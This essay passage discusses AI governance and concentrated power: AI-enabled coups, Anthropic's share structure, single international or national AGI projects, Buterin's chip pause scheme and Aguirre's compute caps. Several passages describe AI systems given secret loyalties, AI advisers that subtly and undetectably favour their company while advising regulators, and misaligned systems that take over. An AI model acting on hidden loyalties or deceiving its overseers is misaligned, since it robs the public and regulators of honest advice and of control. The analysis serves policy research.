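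This objection holds even if those in power have good intentions. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies this test to a superintelligence that governs people, but the test applies equally to human officials who command one. A kind and sensible AI authority would still dominate people who could not overrule or dismiss it.

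### Rulers who no longer need people

In March 1920 rebel soldiers seized Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and millions of workers went on strike. Kapp gave up after four days. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners wanted an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament, but its officers refused and the coup soon collapsed. If AI systems had done the work of these soldiers, officials and strikers, the coup leaders would not have needed their cooperation.

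*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could exploit this. A head of state might have military AI trained to obey him rather than the law. Company leaders might give their systems a secret loyalty, which later models could inherit if those systems helped build them. Or one group might have sole access to AI so good at hacking or strategy that nobody else could resist it. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and armies may be careful with autonomous weapons. But rivalry between great powers could make armies less cautious, and a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

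A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that an AI-enabled coup would also make it easier for AI to take over. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems, and could hardly use other people to keep those systems in check. If the systems were misaligned, the plotters might disempower everyone else and then lose power themselves.

A group could also gain control by getting rich. Suppose a company produces 1 per cent of the world's output and doubles its production every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3 per cent. It would outproduce everyone else combined after seven years, and produce 99 per cent of the world's output after fourteen. Hadshar thinks this is possible but sees many complications, and Hanson's arguments about trade and copying give reason to doubt that any company could sustain that growth. It is more plausible that a few AI companies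 would pay most of a country's taxes, which could weaken its government's ties to its citizens in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

In Hadshar's fictional example, the danger comes from a body meant to supervise AI. In 2029 an American company called Apex AI automates its own research. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president tries to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60 per cent of the country's AI computing power, the council's economic models predict disaster and the attempt fails. The AI advisers subtly favour Apex, but nobody outside the company has a model good enough to detect this.

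The council in this story suffers from ordinary regulatory capture, without anyone staging a coup. The problem is worse because the council relies on the company it supervises to tell it what is going on.

Hadshar calls these routes speculative and thinks people may well prevent them, since nearly everyone would lose out, including most people who are powerful now. She recommends auditing models for secret loyalties, training AI to follow the law, protecting whistleblowers, and giving legislators and auditors access to the best systems. She also warns that stricter government oversight could stop a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. Her list doesn't include a halt, though one that kept anyone from building superintelligence would also keep anyone from using it to seize a country.

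### Who controls a leading developer now

Leaving AI companies alone would not keep power dispersed either. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public (*Form S-1*, 2026). *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company will have five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy. Through a company of their own, the seven co-founders hold a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which they can do without losing any of these votes.

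This protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to take more risks for profit, but it also means that outside shareholders can't stop the founders from taking such risks themselves. The trust is the main internal check, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule it if the employees side with them. He also reads the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it. The people with the most control over the company would therefore also have the most control over the step that could put it far ahead.

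The founders' control ends once their holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. He thinks the trust looks like a competent governance body, but not one that specialises in AI safety. Governments, courts and the companies that rent chips to Anthropic also limit what the founders can do.

Employees can be a stronger check than a company's charter. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Buterin thought the board had behaved terribly by making a huge decision based on secret information and refusing to explain it. Whichever side was right, the staff won because OpenAI couldn't operate without them. A company whose AI systems did nearly all the work could ignore such a threat.

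### One project instead of many

Some people who worry about a race would replace the competing companies with one project. They disagree about who should run it.

| Who would run it | What it gains in safety | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| A multinational consortium | No rival to race against, and one project to inspect | No outside project could restrain it |
| One national government | A longer lead over foreign rivals and tighter security | One government, or one leader, could dominate everyone |
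| A coalition of democracies | A long lead, with several governments able to object | The members could dominate other countries |

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the consortium in 2023 and called it MAGIC, for Multinational AGI Consortium. Unlike MIRI's treaty, their plan would let one institution, the consortium, keep developing advanced AI while its members enforced a ban on everyone else. The consortium could take as long as it needed on safety, since nobody could overtake it without breaking the ban. Buterin thinks that if such a consortium built superintelligence, it would naturally become a minimal world government. Countries could then vote against the consortium only if its own rules let them and it chose to obey those rules.

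A national project wouldn't need the world's agreement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to win a decisive lead and then make China accept limits on its AI. Barnett and Scher rated this path highly dangerous for every risk except misuse. Buterin thinks it could combine the flaws of a race with those of centralisation. Aguirre doubts that a new Manhattan Project would speed up American AI much, because companies are already spending about as much money and effort as they can. He expects it mainly to provoke a similar project in China and make an international agreement harder.

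Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the effects on racing more closely. A country with a longer lead has more room to slow down later, so pooling American computing power might make the race with China safer. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 the five largest American developers together had about 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone. But a merged project would face no American rival of similar strength that could expose or resist it. China might also respond by speeding up. Forethought finds it very unclear which effect is larger, and tentatively opposes merging the projects because of the danger of concentrated power. It recommends improving whichever arrangement exists.

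Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours a project run by a coalition of democratic countries with fixed voting shares. Countries outside the coalition would get major benefits and credible promises that nobody would violate their sovereignty. The arrangement would be temporary, and governments would negotiate a permanent one later.

Forethought has also discussed Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and ten other countries founded in 1964 under a temporary agreement, as a model. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes, but it needed some support from other members to make important decisions. In 1973 a permanent agreement replaced the temporary one and reduced American influence. This precedent is encouraging for countries that would join as junior partners. But owning most of a satellite network did not let the United States defy everyone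 else, whereas a coalition that controlled a superintelligence might be able to ignore the date its authority was due to end.

Governments could also limit a single project to the expensive first stage of training, and forbid it to sell products, lobby or use the model for its own ends. Competing companies would then adapt the model and sell it. This would prevent a race to train larger models without giving one company every customer. However, the project would still have the model before anyone else, so inspectors would have to make sure that nobody there secretly used it or trained it to serve a particular person or group.

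### What Buterin's followers preferred

In November 2023 Buterin asked his followers on social media whether they would rather let one group monopolise highly advanced AI, with a ten-year head start, or delay it by ten years for everyone. He ran three versions of the poll on each of three platforms, with a company, a government or a multinational body as the monopolist. A majority preferred the delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

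People who follow a co-founder of Ethereum are unusually likely to distrust central authority. This is a bigger problem than the small samples, since even with only 100 voters, a two-to-one result has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Many followers may also have voted in more than one poll, so the nine results can't be treated as independent evidence. The question also offered only two options, so somebody who preferred several licensed companies, or open development by everyone, could not say so.

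The polls show that some people who dislike central control would accept a strict limit if it applied to everyone. Buterin concluded that regulators might be making a political mistake by trying to confine AI to a few approved developers. He suggested that it could be more popular to ban extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with exceptions for medicine, and require developers to open-source the models that remained legal. No one would get a monopoly on the banned systems, and companies would have less chance to profit from keeping the legal ones secret. But open-sourced models can't be recalled, so the ban would have to start well below the level at which a model became dangerous.

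### A limit for everyone or a monopoly for someone

Critics of decentralisation reply that somebody has to be able to stop every reckless project, because a single one could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom has imagined an extreme version of this control, in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads sound and video for machines to check. He presents it as a possible response to technologies that would let almost anyone destroy civilisation, and he recognises how easily a government could abuse it.

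Buterin answers that control comes in degrees, and that people often go straight to the extreme version. As long as superintelligence requires enormous data centres, governments can monitor them and leave homes and laptops alone. He also insists that if the world has to limit people, it should limit everyone equally instead of letting one side dominate.

A limit gives its enforcers much less power than a monopoly would. An official who closes a data centre prevents somebody from using it but doesn't gain an army of AI systems. Aguirre concedes that his proposal would resemble nationalising computing power, because governments would have so much say over its use. He still considers it much safer than a merger between a government and the leading AI companies, which would give officials the most powerful models.

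The difference shrinks if the enforcers can exempt themselves. Buterin thinks military projects are the most likely source of a catastrophe, and notes that governments normally exempt their own armed forces from safety rules. A law that closed every private project but let the army continue would create the monopoly that decentralists fear. A limit that applies to every country can also be enforced unequally. MIRI's draft would ban the same training runs everywhere, but China and the United States could veto inspections and smaller countries could not. Decentralists could reasonably accept a limit if inspectors from other countries can check the enforcers' own computers.

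### Buterin's pause button

Buterin has proposed a way to build equal treatment into the hardware. Each new industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that lets it run only if it receives a digital signature every week from each of three international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The signatures wouldn't identify a particular device, so the bodies would have to authorise every chip or none, and could not switch off only one country's chips.

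The scheme is meant to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI starts to look dangerous, so that people have time to prepare. Consumer devices would be exempt. Buterin thinks the nuisance of connecting to the internet every week would discourage governments from extending the scheme to them.

The chips keep running only if all three bodies sign, so any one of them can stop the chips. Suppose a government or company has a one in ten chance of capturing each body, independently of the others.

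| Signatures needed each week | Chance it could shut the chips down | Chance it could keep them running against the others' wishes |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 27% | 0.1% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any one | 0.1% | 27% |

Buterin's version is therefore very good at preventing a captured body from blocking a pause, but it lets any one body threaten the whole AI industry. A government that controlled one body could demand concessions every week in return for its signature. It couldn't switch off only its rivals' chips, because its own would stop too. Capturing a body would therefore let it blackmail others, which is much less useful than a monopoly on AI.

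Deadlock would have the same effect as a deliberate pause. If the three bodies could not agree, the chips would stop within a week, including those that hospitals and power companies had come to depend on. This is the safer way to fail if superintelligence is imminent. In ordinary times, a shutdown would be so disruptive that governments might demand a bypass, which could then become permanent.

Defection is the hardest problem. A country that makes its own chips could leave out the lock. Suppose it secretly had 2 per cent of the world's AI computing power in unlocked chips. If a pause cut everyone else's computing power by 90 per cent, they would still have about five times as much as that country, but after a 99 per cent cut, it would have about twice as much as everyone else combined. A deeper pause protects people better from an escaped AI, but it also gives a government more to gain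 by cheating. Inspectors would have to find nearly all the unlocked chips before anybody could safely use the deeper pause.

The lock would also take time to spread. If total computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year and every chip made from today had a lock, unlocked chips would still provide 38 per cent of the total after one year and 15 per cent after two. Unless manufacturers could add the lock to existing chips, a pause could not cover 90 per cent of computing power for almost two and a half years, or 99 per cent for almost five. Aguirre thinks many existing chips already have the security features needed for a first version of such controls.

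### Aguirre's closed gates

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes limiting AI at all times, not only in an emergency. Aguirre worries most about systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. He would allow powerful AI that lacks at least one of these, such as a highly intelligent program that only predicts the shapes of proteins.

His proposal has four parts. Developers would report how much computing power they use. Governments would cap the compute that goes into a model at 10²⁷ FLOP and its running speed at 10²⁰ operations a second. Developers of systems with all three dangerous properties would be strictly liable for harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Regulators would license more capable systems only with stronger evidence that people could control them.

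The cap is a thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's draft and about twice the compute xAI used for Grok 4. No model had reached it when Aguirre proposed it in March 2025. At the speeds assumed earlier for H100s, the Colossus 2 data centre could now reach it in about eleven days, so the cap would affect today's largest developers. The cap alone would not rule out dangerous systems that need less compute, which is why he adds liability and licences.

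Chips could enforce part of this themselves. A chip might perform only a limited amount of computation before it needed a new permit. A station could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a message, because no signal travels faster than light. If the reply arrives within two thousandths of a second, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the station.

Whoever issued the permits would have great power. Aguirre notes that by default this would be the company selling the chips, which for much of the world's AI is Nvidia. He suggests instead requiring approval from a minimum number out of several governors. That would make capture harder, but unlike Buterin's signatures, the permits could differ between users. A captured group of governors could therefore deny computing power to its opponents while still allowing it for its friends.

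Deadlock would create the opposite danger to Buterin's scheme. If governments couldn't agree to lower the cap as training methods improved, developers could legally build more capable systems every year. Defection would be difficult while so few companies make advanced chips, but would get easier if more countries learned to make them. Aguirre accepts that the caps will become harder to maintain, but thinks they would still give people valuable time.

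He also wants to share the benefits of the AI that remains legal. Governments could build public AI systems. They could also tax AI companies and invest the money in a fund that owns part of those companies and pays everyone a dividend. AI assistants would have a legal duty to put their users' interests before their developers'. These measures could reduce economic inequality, but people who depended on a dividend would still need some political power to stop a government from cancelling it.

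### Giving more people a say over a few systems

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* project, describes another possibility in an interview summarised by Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours. The world might have only a handful of superintelligent systems, which would control everything from robot armies to the information people see. Countries would enforce AI agreements through verification built into the hardware, and democratic processes would decide what values the systems should have. Kokotajlo gives humanity a 25 to 30 per cent chance of reaching this better future, and expects an AI takeover by default.

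This proposal accepts that capability will be concentrated but tries to keep power from being concentrated too. It would be fairer than letting seven founders or one president choose the systems' values. But the public could vote for one set of values while the engineers secretly trained in another. If voters and governments couldn't agree, the systems would presumably keep the values their builders had given them, so the builders would gain from a deadlock. A country could also defect by copying a system's weights and retraining it to serve that country alone.

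A further difficulty, according to Rost, is that courts, legislatures and regulators could all fail together when overseeing a superintelligence. They can usually check an institution independently, so one may notice a problem that another misses. With a superintelligence, they would all depend on the same limited human ability to understand what the system was doing. People could still have a legal right to shut it down, but the right would be useless if they lacked the abilities needed to exercise it.

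Aguirre thinks people would fail to control a superintelligence no matter who had a vote. He compares a person commanding one to a fern in charge of General Motors. The company's rules might require everyone to do what the fern wants, but the fern couldn't follow what the company was doing or notice when somebody changed the rules. If he is right, people can share power over superintelligence only by deciding together whether to build it.
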